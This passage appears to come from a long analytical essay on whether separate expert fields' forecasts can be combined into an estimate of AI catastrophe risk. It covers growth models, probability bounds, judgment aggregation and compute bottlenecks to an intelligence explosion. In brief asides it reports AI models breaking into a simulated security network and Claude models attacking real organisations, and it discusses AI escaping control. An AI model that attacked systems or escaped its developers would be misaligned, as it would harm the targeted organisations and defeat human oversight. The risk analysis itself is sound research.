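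The Forecasting Research Institute's wider standing panel, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), has since given somewhat higher figures. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026), the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%.

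### What a growth forecast says about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked the same panel about catastrophe a few weeks earlier. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's probability that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median was 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 5% and 10% if it is rapid. The question differs slightly from AI catastrophe as defined here, because it counts a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity but not a loss of control that killed no one.

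The panel associated rapid progress with both 5% growth in 2050 and a 5% chance of mass death by then. These answers are consistent, because if AI kills a tenth of humanity in five out of a hundred possible futures, those five hardly change the median growth rate. The growth forecast is therefore not reassurance about safety.

Growth also measures output, not control. If AI systems ran most companies and nobody could overrule them, the economy might grow faster. Slow growth doesn't prove safety either, since a system could escape its developer while most firms were still deciding whether to buy it. Coey (2025) points out that overall growth could even stagnate while AI transformed whole sectors, because those sectors' products would become cheaper and count for less in total output.

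Growth models bear indirectly on control, through the value of human work. In the simulation where workers keep two-thirds of all income, companies and governments still need people, but full automation would end that need. Karger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless somebody redistributes the gains. People whose labour nobody needs can't go on strike, and they may have little other power over the people or AI systems that run the machines. Economists can explain the fall in wages, but their models don't cover the loss of political power.

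Charles Jones has tried to connect growth and catastrophe more directly. In slides for a 2025 talk, he asks whether economic analysis can help people think about catastrophic risk, and in earlier work he treated AI as a gamble. Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and that a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year. Using AI for one more year adds 10% to consumption in every later year. It also adds a 1% chance of losing all those years, which is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption in each of them. The gain is larger, so a society that cared only about consumption and survival would keep using AI.

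As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the gain and the loss are then equal. When that happens depends heavily on people's preferences:

- If doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them, the society should continue for 40 years. Consumption would be about 55 times as high (with continuous compounding), and there would be a 33% chance that everyone had died.
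- If doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, the society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance that everyone had died.

This kind of analysis helps decide how much risk would be worth taking. But the 1% is an assumption, and economists have no way to measure it. They are better placed on climate change, where climate scientists supply the forecasts of warming.

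Weak links may also affect the risk. Rapid growth requires machines to take over almost every task, but disrupting a single essential task can cause great harm. In the working-paper version of his essay, Jones therefore suggests that weak links slow the benefits of AI and may speed up the risks. His example is someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. This is a good reason not to assume that the danger is far off just because explosive growth is. It doesn't show that the damage would be permanent, though, and a society that repaired its financial system within a year would not have suffered an AI catastrophe.

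### Slow adoption as a source of safety

The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, all of which took decades to raise productivity measurably. The blog survival8 (2026) records Charles Jones's explanation of electricity's delay. In a steam-powered factory, one central shaft ran through the building. Owners could put electric motors anywhere, but had to physically reorganise the factory to take advantage of this.

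The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a general view of AI on such cases. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they class AI with electricity and the internet as transformative but "normal", rather than treating it as something like a separate species. In their account, inventing a method is only the first step. Companies then have to build products with it, and people have to change their habits and institutions before they get much use out of them. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, so hospitals and power companies won't hand over important decisions just because a model does well on tests. If this is right, people will have years to notice failures and correct them.

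Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, kept the main argument but gave more weight to AI's capabilities. They expect them to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. For example, AI might discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They object both to people who ignore such bottlenecks and to people who want to preserve them, and they ask how regulators could speed up trials without making them less safe.

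They also doubt that AI research is close to being fully automated. When they first tested whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. In the growth models, open-ended research would be one of the remaining weak links. Computing power might be another, since economists are still estimating how far extra researchers can replace it.

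Slow adoption protects against some routes to catastrophe more than others. An AI system that isn't connected to factories, power grids or armies has fewer resources to use against people, which should lower the estimate for Carlsmith's fifth premise. But an AI system can carry out an attack without being widely adopted. The models that broke into the AI Security Institute's simulated network didn't need any company to reorganise its work around them. The evidence about electrification is about owners who chose when to install new machines, so it has little bearing on a machine that acts against its owner's wishes.

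### Who chooses the comparison

The usual objection to *AI as Normal Technology* is that electricity is in the wrong reference class for AI, which is forecasters' term for the set of past cases they compare something with. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that AI may be too different from earlier technologies for the comparison to hold. Charles Jones accepts that there is a case for this, and writes in the working paper that automating intelligence arguably has broader effects than electricity or semiconductors did. Sufficiently capable AI might work out how to reorganise a business around itself, whereas electric motors couldn't redesign factories.

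In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute in effect polled its panel on AI's reference class by asking where AI would rank by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale of technologies. Experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity, as a technology of the century, a 24% chance that it would rank with agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. The superforecasters' averages were nearly the same, although nine months earlier their most common choice had been a level that includes credit cards.

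These answers show a lot of uncertainty, but they don't show which cases to learn from. The scale ranks technologies by how much they changed society, and a technology can be important without spreading quickly or being dangerous. Agriculture, for example, ranks above electricity but took thousands of years to spread.

Even within economic history, the answer depends on how far back one looks. A forecaster who starts from the last 150 years of American growth will expect about 2% a year. One of the Open Philanthropy reports that Karnofsky relied on extrapolated from a much longer period, over which growth had sped up, and projected explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Forecasts based on the longer period have trouble accounting for the steadiness of recent growth, while those based on the last 150 years leave out every earlier acceleration. Economic historians can check the figures for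 both periods, but they can't tell from the figures which period will be the better guide to growth under AI.

No field has clear authority over which reference class to use for AI. Historians know the past cases best but have no special knowledge of AI. Philosophers of probability have long studied the general problem that any event belongs to many classes with different track records, but they have not agreed on a rule for choosing one. Superforecasters choose reference classes all the time, but they have no track record on AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor know a great deal about AI but had to rely on other people's work for the history.

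Several fields could together help decide whether electricity is the right comparison for AI. Factory owners may have been slow to electrify because skilled people took a long time to work out how to redesign factories. They may also have been waiting for their old steam engines to wear out. Capable AI could shorten the first kind of delay much more than the second. Historians could estimate how much each contributed, and machine learning researchers could assess whether AI will be able to do the redesigning. Without such an answer, anyone who defers to the economists' growth forecasts also accepts a comparison with electricity that economists have no special authority to make.

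## Whether answers to the parts fix an answer to the whole

The reply's fourth premise is that the fields' answers combine into a verdict on AI catastrophe, or at least a useful limit. This could be false even if the experts in each field agreed. Suppose every part of the question had a perfect expert, who always gave exactly the probability that the evidence supports. Mathematics would then determine whether their answers settle the whole question, and the result would depend on what people asked them.

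### Separate probabilities

Suppose a catastrophe happens if and only if six claims are all true, and six experts each give their own claim an unconditional probability of 80%. Imagine 100 equally likely futures, so that each claim is false in 20 of them. If all six claims are false in the same 20 futures, the probability of catastrophe is 80%. But the six groups of 20 could instead cover all 100 futures, in which case at least one claim is false in every future and the probability of catastrophe is zero. Both cases are consistent with the experts' answers, so those answers don't determine the probability of catastrophe.

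Mathematicians call the general rule the Boole–Fréchet bounds, after George Boole and Maurice Fréchet. If *n* claims have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ P(all *n* claims are true) ≤ min(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ).

The probability that all the claims are true can't exceed that of the least likely claim, because they can't all be true unless that one is. The lower limit is calculated as if no two claims were ever false together. It is 1 minus the sum of the probabilities that each claim is false, or zero if that result is negative.

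| Probability of each of six claims | Lowest possible total | Total if the claims are independent | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 1.6% | 50% |
| 80% | 0% | 26% | 80% |
| 90% | 40% | 53% | 90% |
| 99% | 94% | 94% | 99% |

Claims are independent if learning that some of them are true wouldn't change the probability of the others. People often multiply separate probabilities as if the claims were independent, but none of the six experts has said that they are, and for AI they probably aren't. Soares points out that a civilisation competent at one task is likely to be competent at others. Anything that makes several claims true or false together in this way tends to raise the probability that all of them are true above the product of their separate probabilities. The six answers aren't enough to work out how far above, and they limit the overall probability to a narrow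 range only when every expert is close to certain.

### Conditional probabilities

The gap disappears if the experts answer in sequence. For any two claims A and B, independent or not,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A is true).

The rule extends to any number of claims, as long as each expert assumes all the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith's premises take this form.

Smith, Barons and Leonelli (2015), in *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems*, illustrate the difference with food safety. One panel of experts judges whether food has become poisonous, and a quality-control panel judges whether inspectors would catch it before sale. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of batches are poisonous and that controls are inadequate for 10% of batches. Poisonous food could then reach the public in anything from 0% to 10% of batches. If the quality-control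 panel instead judges that controls are inadequate for 40% of *poisonous* batches, the share reaching the public is exactly 10% × 40%, or 4% of all batches.

Even with good data, experts can get the whole wrong if each looks only at their own part. In another of Smith and colleagues' examples, two panels use the same sample of 100 items, of which 50 have fault A, 50 have fault B, and 5 have both. Each panel counts one fault and reports 50%. Multiplying the two reports gives 25% as the share of items with both faults, but the true share is 5%. If the second panel had counted fault B only among the 50 items with fault A, it would have found 5 in 50, or 10%, and 50% × 10% gives the correct 5%.

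Conditional answers therefore solve the mathematical problem, but they require each expert to reason from assumptions outside their own subject. The quality-control panel has to know something about how food becomes poisonous, since a factory careless enough to let that happen may also have careless inspectors. Any order gives the same product, so an organiser can choose the one that makes the assumptions most familiar, but with six claims the last expert always has to assume five things that other people study.

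Six answers are also enough only if the catastrophe requires all six claims to be true. Otherwise, someone has to say what happens when a claim is false, and covering every combination of true and false claims takes 63 probabilities. That number falls to 11 if the probability of each claim depends only on whether the previous one is true, but the experts would have to agree on that beforehand.

### How disagreement multiplies

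Experts within each field disagree, and multiplying the fields' answers makes the disagreement larger. Suppose that expert opinion on each of six conditional questions, one per field, ranges from 40% to 80%. Multiplying the six lowest answers gives 0.4%, and multiplying the six highest gives 26%. The highest answer to each question is only twice the lowest, but the products differ by a factor of 64. If one field settled its dispute completely, they would still differ by a factor of 32.

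These extremes occur only if the truth lies at the same end of the range in every field. If each correct answer is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 80%, independently of the others, the average total is 4.7%, and the total lies between 2% and 8% more than four times in five. Someone who could justify these assumptions would have learned a good deal from the six fields, despite their disagreements.

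If all six fields relied on the same forecasts of AI progress, and those forecasts underestimated its pace, the fields could all be wrong in the same direction. An outsider can see how much the members of a field disagree, but can't tell from that disagreement whether the fields share a mistake.

### When one field can set a limit

A person may not need an exact total. If a catastrophe requires every step, and researchers in one field give their step a probability of 2%, then by their estimate the whole risk is at most 2%. This limit holds however the steps are related and whatever probabilities other fields give to theirs. An estimate of 98% for one step does not set a minimum for the whole risk, because another step might be impossible.

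If any one of several routes would be enough for a catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is at least that of the most likely route and at most the sum of all the routes' probabilities. Six routes with a 10% chance each therefore give a total between 10% and 60%, or 47% if they are independent.

| A field's answer on its own part | If catastrophe needs every part | If any one part is enough |
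|---|---|---|
| 2% | The total is at most 2% | The total could be anything from 2% up |
| 98% | The total could be anything up to 98% | The total is at least 98% |

So the choice of list determines which side could settle the question with one field's answer. A sceptic using a list like Carlsmith's needs only one field to be confident that its step won't happen, while a pessimist using a list like Soares's, where survival requires several things to go right, needs only one field to be confident that one of them won't. Either still has to show that the step or requirement is necessary. For example, if economists thought there was only a 2% chance of strong incentives to build power-seeking AI, the risk could still exceed 2%, because someone might build it out of curiosity. The upper limit would be 2% plus the probability of a catastrophe without such incentives.

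Most routes to catastrophe require sufficiently capable AI, so machine learning researchers have the best chance of setting a cap on the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed an expert panel in spring 2026, and the median answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Someone who defers to the panel should therefore give at most 20% to a catastrophe by 2039 that requires AGI as the panel defined it. But the same experts gave AGI an 80% chance by 2100, which hardly limits the risk over the century. Someone who defers to the AI Futures Project's forecasters gets no useful cap even for this decade.

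A cap is also only as reliable as the field that sets it. If a field's confident denials are wrong one time in ten, its denial justifies a cap of about 10%, however small a figure its experts give. An astronomer's dismissal of space travel in the 1920s would have capped the chance of a Moon landing near zero, though astronomers had no special knowledge of engines. Anyone using a cap should therefore check that field's claim to expertise on its step more carefully than any other field's, because the answers to the other steps can't correct a mistake there.

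### Yes-or-no verdicts

Many experts report conclusions instead of probabilities, and conclusions are also hard to combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes three judges deciding a contract case. The defendant is liable only if the contract banned a certain action and the defendant did it. One judge accepts both conditions. Another accepts only that the contract banned the action, and the third accepts only that the defendant did it. A majority accepts each condition, yet a majority finds the defendant not liable. Philosophers call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

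Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger prove in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation* that votes obey the same bounds as probabilities. If two of three judges accept each condition, as few as 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 may accept both, and in this court only one does.

Replacing majority voting with another rule doesn't remove the problem. In *Collective Wisdom*, the philosopher Christian List discusses a theorem he proved with Franz Dietrich. Suppose a procedure must accept any consistent set of individual opinions, reach a verdict on every proposition, and decide each proposition by the same rule, using only the opinions on that proposition. If the propositions are connected as they are in the court case, and the group's verdicts must be consistent, then a single person determines all the verdicts. The group adopts either that person's opinions or, absurdly, the opposite of them.

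A group can avoid this result by voting only on the premises and deriving the conclusion from them, in which case the court would hold the defendant liable. This keeps the group's judgments consistent, but it can commit the group to a conclusion that most of its members reject. List takes an example from the French Constituent Assembly of 1789, which had to choose between one legislative chamber and two. The reactionaries thought a second chamber would stabilise the regime, but they didn't want it stabilised. The radicals wanted stability but thought a second chamber would undermine it. Only the moderates both wanted stability and expected a second chamber to provide it. The Assembly voted on the conclusion alone and rejected a second chamber, although a majority accepted each premise in its favour.

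Probabilities can produce the same effect. An alignment researcher and a political scientist might agree that a catastrophe requires two independent failures, one technical and one political. The alignment researcher gives the technical failure 90% and the political failure 10%, while the political scientist gives them 10% and 90%. Both therefore put the chance of catastrophe at 9%. Averaging their answers on each part gives 50% for each failure and 25% for catastrophe. Deferring to each specialist on their own subject gives 90% for each failure and 81% for catastrophe.

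Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part two*, take this premise-based approach to combining probabilities. In the AI case, it gives a very different answer from averaging the specialists' totals. Lewis's rule gives 9% if the two specialists count as experts on the whole question, and 81% if each counts as an expert only on their own part. The higher figure could be right even though both specialists would reject it, because each reached 9% by relying on an amateur opinion of the other's subject. Soares believes that technical and policy people do make this mistake about each other. But if specialists were most hopeful about the subjects they knew best, the premise-based approach would turn two estimates of 9% into a total of 1%.

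### One premise for each group of specialists

List also describes the distributed premise-based procedure, a version of the premise-based method for specialists. The group divides into subgroups, each subgroup votes on one premise, and the group derives the conclusion from the results. This is the same as piecewise deference, except that the subgroups supply votes instead of probabilities.

Specialising makes each person more accurate but leaves fewer people to judge each premise. In List's example, 20 people who are each right 60% of the time have about a 76% chance of reaching the correct majority verdict on a premise. If they split into two groups of ten and specialising raises each person's accuracy to 70%, each group has an 85% chance of being right about its premise. For a split to help, specialising must improve accuracy more when people are already good judges and there are more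 premises. Among 52 people who are right 75% of the time, a four-way split helps only if it raises their accuracy above 91%. These figures assume that people make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely within a field whose members read the same journals.

Even accurate specialists often miss a true conclusion that depends on many premises. Suppose that five fields each judge one premise of an argument for catastrophe, and that each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. A procedure that accepts the conclusion only if all five fields accept their premises will accept it 59% of the time when all the premises are true. When exactly one premise is false, the procedure wrongly accepts the conclusion only about 7% of the time (0.1 × 0.9⁴), because the field judging that premise must be wrong and the other four right.

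A person who followed the procedure would therefore dismiss a real catastrophe 41% of the time. If any one of five routes were enough to cause a catastrophe, the same person would detect a single real route at least 90% of the time, but would raise a false alarm 41% of the time when no route was real. Which error matters more depends on how much harm each would do, and most people would not consider the harms equal.

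Converting probabilities into verdicts also discards information that people need when making decisions about risk. If five fields each give their conditional claim 60%, every verdict is "yes" and so is the conclusion, although the probability of catastrophe is 8%. If four fields say 99% and one says 45%, the conclusion is "no", although the probability is 43%. Yes-or-no verdicts suit a court, which has to decide for one side, but someone deciding how much to spend on AI safety needs to know whether the risk is 8% or 43%.

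A strong theoretical result still supports the procedure. In *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, Hartmann and Sprenger (2011) prove that voting on the premises is the best unbiased method for judging every premise and the conclusion correctly. An unbiased method treats "true" and "false" verdicts on a premise alike. Someone who thinks a missed catastrophe is much worse than a false alarm would have good reason to prefer a biased method. The proof assumes that everyone is equally accurate and better than chance, that they judge independently, and that no premise logically settles another. Hartmann and Sprenger add that the advantage over the most obvious alternative, adopting the complete set of verdicts with the most supporters, is often small.

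Voting on the premises may lose its advantage for someone who cares only about the conclusion. *Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) compares voting on the premises with voting directly on the conclusion, and Hartmann and colleagues explored the comparison further. When each of two premises had a 30% chance of being true and people were right 56% or 64% of the time, voting on the premises did worse, because small groups too often accepted false premises by chance. When people were right 80% of the time, the two methods gave nearly the same results. The same problem could arise with AI risk, where the record of forecasts gives little assurance that experts are much better than chance on the hardest parts.

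### How much weight specialists deserve

Deferring fully to the field responsible for a premise means ignoring everyone else's opinion of it. In *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*, Terzopoulou and Endriss consider a group in which some members have judged one premise carefully and others have judged two premises less accurately. They prove that the best rule counts everyone but gives specialists more weight, with each person's weight equal to the logarithm of the odds that they are right.

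Their example is a hiring committee with one day to read a candidate's two papers. One professor spends the whole day on one paper and calls it excellent. Two colleagues read both papers and say the same paper isn't excellent. Suppose the professor is right 70% of the time and each colleague is right 60% of the time. The professor's odds of being right are 7 to 3, or 2.33. Each colleague's odds are 1.5, and since they agree, their combined odds are 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. The committee should narrowly favor the professor's judgment, but a third such colleague who agreed with the other two would change the result.

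This counts against the strict form of the reply's third premise. If superforecasters who consider the whole AI question are only a little less accurate on each part than the specialists, a person who ignores them loses useful evidence. But the rule also assumes that people judge independently, so ten generalists who have all read the same popular book about AI should count for less than ten separate opinions.

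Terzopoulou and Endriss also find that people who want the group to find the truth have no reason to misreport their judgments. People who mainly want to be seen agreeing with the group are tempted to lie if they know the others' answers in advance. People who want the group to share their own opinion can gain by misreporting if they choose which premises to answer, but not if somebody else assigns the premises. An organiser who consulted several fields about AI would therefore do well to assign the questions and collect all the answers before revealing any.

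This precaution doesn't help if people care about the conclusion itself. List points out that the French reactionaries could have blocked a second chamber by falsely denying that it would stabilise the regime. He adds that whoever chooses the premises may be able to control the outcome without anyone lying.

### Conditions for combining separate panels

Statisticians have worked out conditions under which separate panels of experts can each assess their own subject and still produce a coherent overall assessment, roughly meaning one that a single person could hold without contradiction. Leonelli and Smith set out such a framework in *Bayesian decision support for complex systems with many distributed experts* (2015), and with colleagues they developed it for nuclear accidents and for household food poverty in the English county of Warwickshire. *A decision support system for addressing food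 security in the UK* (2020) describes panels that defer to one another just as the reply recommends, each adopting the others' models and reasoning on the others' subjects.

Leonelli, Riccomagno and Smith (2017), in *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making*, illustrate the method with a choice about free school meals. Doctors judge the effects on health, teachers judge exam results, sociologists judge social cohesion, and policymakers judge the cost. Before anyone gives a number, the panels have to work as one body and agree on four matters:

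- which policies they are comparing
- what form the scoring of outcomes should take
- which variables matter, and which of them depend on which others
- who is expert about what, so that everyone adopts the relevant panel's beliefs as their own

Even then, the panels' answers may not determine a result. Smith and colleagues call a system "adequate" if the answers give every policy a single score, which is close to what the reply's fourth premise requires. They also require each piece of evidence to be either common to all the panels or held by the panel whose subject it concerns, so that the combined system stays coherent as the panels learn more. A panel's own evidence must not bear on another panel's questions, and the shared evidence must leave the panels' uncertainties unconnected.

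| Condition | Does it hold for AI catastrophe? |
|---|---|
| The panels assume the same policies | Not at present, but an organiser could arrange it |
| They agree on how to score outcomes | Necessary for choosing a policy, but not for estimating a probability |
| They agree on the variables and how these are connected | No, because published lists contain different claims |
| They agree on who is expert about what | Only for some claims, since others have no claimant |
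| The evidence divides cleanly between them | No |

The policy condition is easy to overlook. A political scientist who expects strict regulation and an economist who expects none are describing different futures, so their answers shouldn't go into the same calculation. Telling both which policy to assume would solve this.

Shared variables are harder to deal with. In the food project, the price of oil affects how much food farms produce, what it costs to transport and whether households can afford it. If the panels used different oil prices, their answers would contradict one another, so they have to use a common forecast. In the AI question, the speed of AI progress similarly affects how much time researchers have to solve alignment, how well security teams can prepare and how quickly companies come to depend on AI. Forecasts of AI progress differ by decades, so specialists who each choose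 their own could easily assume different speeds.

Even if every panel used the same average forecast of AI progress, multiplying their answers could give the wrong result. Suppose that progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that two claims each have an 80% chance of being true if it is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow, with no other connection between them. Each panel averages over the two speeds and reports 50%, and multiplying gives 25%. But the chance that both claims are true is 64% if progress is fast and 4% if it is slow, which averages to 34%. With six such claims, the multiplied figure is 1.6% and the correct figure is 13%. The panels could avoid this error by giving separate answers for fast and slow progress, or by treating the truth of earlier claims as evidence that progress is fast. Smith and colleagues report a similar mistake in the European system for nuclear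 emergencies, built after the Chernobyl accident, whose modules passed one another single averages and effectively ignored the uncertainty around them.

The evidence about AI doesn't divide cleanly between disciplines either. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI Security Institute's hardened network, that was evidence about both computer defences and how fast AI is improving. The four incidents in which Claude models attacked real organisations revealed weaknesses in both Anthropic's security and its training. A machine learning panel and a security panel would each want to use these results. Smith and colleagues prove that a system of panels is no longer guaranteed to be coherent once it takes in evidence like this, which doesn't separate by panel.

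Their usual remedy is a protocol that admits only good-quality, clearly relevant evidence. It would exclude, for example, an unpublished study suggesting that predictions of cancer deaths after Chernobyl were greatly exaggerated, even if the health panel found it convincing. This produces a cautious assessment that the panels can defend in public. That makes sense for a county council's policy on school meals, but for AI it would exclude much of the most informative evidence about the current pace of progress, which companies keep confidential, and leave the panels relying on studies of outdated models.

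Smith and colleagues also suggest forming panels around the available evidence as well as around areas of expertise. For AI, one panel could bring together machine learning researchers and security specialists to interpret tests and accidents that concern them both, instead of asking each field for its own number. They could then judge how their two questions are connected while looking at the same data. This approach would still defer to experts, but no established field currently supplies such a group.

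## Questions that fall between the fields

The philosopher Elijah Millgram thinks arguments that span many fields tend to go wrong because nobody can tell when one of the steps has failed. Nguyen reports Millgram's example of an argument for using a certain kind of shielding in nuclear reactors. The premises come from particle physics, the inferences from chemistry and the conclusion from nuclear engineering, so no single person controls every step. Every argument has defeaters, conditions that would stop it from working. Specialists learn to spot the defeaters in their own field but tend to miss them in arguments they borrow from another.

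Concrete shielding shows how this could happen. Concrete stops neutrons partly because it contains water, which it loses when it gets hot. Suppose a physicist correctly calculates how thick a wall must be, a chemist knows that hot concrete dries out, and an engineer knows how hot the wall will get. The wall could still let too much radiation through if nobody connects these facts. Reactor engineers know about this problem, but they have had decades of working reactors to learn from.

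A gap between two fields is a question that neither field studies, but that someone must answer to combine their answers. Any such gap in the AI risk question counts against the reply's fourth premise, that the fields' answers can be combined.

Nguyen considers this the most threatening of Millgram's problems, because finding the true experts in each field doesn't solve it. He proposes that fields exchange less. For example, someone who invents a better blood test for dopamine could set up a laboratory that accepts samples collected in a specified way and returns one number, with a list of things that might have gone wrong. Other scientists would then have to watch for problems only when they send the sample and when they read the result. If the inventor instead explained the test and let them adapt it, they would make mistakes at every step.

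One field can use a number from another when it means the same thing to the people who produce it and the people who use it. But in the 2023 survey of machine learning researchers, the forecast date for AI that can do every job shifted by decades depending on how the question was worded.

Millgram (2018) replies in *Are you Serious?* that outsiders can't easily tell which field deserves credit for a success or blame for a failure. Working reactors reflect well on the physics that engineers used, but most people don't know which parts of physics those were. He suggests looking at all the fields that depend on a discipline, because a pattern of trouble among several of them would point to a problem with the discipline itself. That check requires a steady flow of results, which forecasts of AI progress may supply but forecasts of AI catastrophe can't.

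### Whether researchers can replace computing power

Specialists in alignment, computer security and law all need to know whether AI could speed up its own development, but none of them can answer the question. If AI systems did the work of AI researchers, they might build better AI systems, which would do the research faster still. A rapid acceleration would leave less time to solve alignment, strengthen computer defences or pass laws.

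Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and a company can't copy chips the way it copies software. The outcome therefore depends on the elasticity of substitution again, this time between research labour and computing power instead of between tasks. Suppose that both start at 1 and matter equally. With an elasticity of 0.5, the pace of progress is 2 ÷ (1/*K* + 1/*L*), where *K* is computing power and *L* is labour. If *K* stays at 1, the pace can't exceed 2 however large *L* becomes. Other elasticities give very different limits:

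| Elasticity | Greatest speed-up from unlimited AI researchers, with computing power fixed |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.83 | About 30 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The 30-fold figure appears in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an online post by Davidson. The post quotes the research group Epoch AI as saying it knew of no good estimate of how strongly the two inputs depend on each other.

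Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily computing power can substitute for researchers. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies responded by buying much more computing power per employee, that would suggest that the two inputs are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so by this measure limited computing power wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion.

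They then tried a version in which researchers need full-size experiments instead of raw computing power. Suppose a company's computing power for research grows tenfold while its largest models need a hundred times as much. The company can do ten times as many calculations but run only a tenth as many full-size experiments. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Depending on the version, the same data support either no limit on the speed-up or no speed-up at all.

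Economists know how to estimate an elasticity from prices and purchases, but they can't use that data to tell which version of the estimate is right. The choice depends largely on whether small experiments show what will work in the largest models, which is a machine learning question. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about frontier models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales and might get better at it.

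The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu's staff numbers don't separate researchers from other employees. They assumed that every company in every year had a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on one news report about how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024. Their second version uses this ratio to count full-size experiments, and they warn that its estimate could be badly wrong because the ratio is fixed. Later evidence suggests that even OpenAI divided its computing power very differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of the company's research and development computing power in 2024, and final training runs 10%.

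Whitfill and Wu report that their results survived several checks, including using only data from DeepMind, whose wage figures they trust most. But when they changed how they calculated the price of computing power, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the result as qualitatively unchanged, although the estimate crossed the line from unlimited to limited acceleration.

### Later attempts at the same question

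Researchers have since approached the question in other ways but have not settled it. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated how much AI software improves when research effort doubles. Their central estimates were above the level needed for an explosion. When they allowed for computing power, assuming an elasticity of exactly one, the estimates fell by two-thirds and were all below that level. They proposed giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much each group discovered.

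Whitfill and Wu also wrote a paper with Cunningham and six others, which describes the pair's earlier findings as inconclusive. Its method doesn't require knowing the elasticity, because it looks at how much each improvement in AI raises research productivity. The paper puts the threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration at a 15% gain in productivity per point on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained roughly 16 points, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out an acceleration soon.

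Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that an acceleration needs two kinds of progress at once. AI systems must become able to do more of the tasks in AI research, because the tasks left to humans limit the overall pace. They must also do more work with the same computing power, because a fixed supply of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Progress on both was fast enough for an acceleration in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs.

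Tadepalli warns that the 49% isn't a probability. The model also covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, and leaves out what their experiments need. Someone who wanted a probability of rapid acceleration for a larger calculation might easily use the 49%, and would then miss the possible bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. This is the kind of defeater Millgram had in mind, and a busy reader from another field could overlook it even though Tadepalli states it plainly.

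Other researchers have begun to measure substitution directly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. The models and 24 human experts worked on eight research problems, and the same AI system wrote the code for all of them, so that only their judgment differed. The best human attempts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing power as the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

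This is good evidence that better judgment can replace some computing power. But each attempt had at most 40 hours on a single chip, and the bottleneck may appear only in experiments that take thousands of chips. Forecasts can depend heavily on whether the result holds at that scale. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the probability that better research judgment alone would set off a runaway acceleration rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe the substitution as naive, but the size of these changes shows how much an answer in one field can depend on a measurement from another.

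### A forecast that waited for a condition already met

An expert can give a sound conditional answer and still be wrong about whether the condition holds. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, is an unusually clear example. The institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median specialist put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when specialists were asked to assume that AI could match a top team of human specialists on a demanding test of practical problem-solving.

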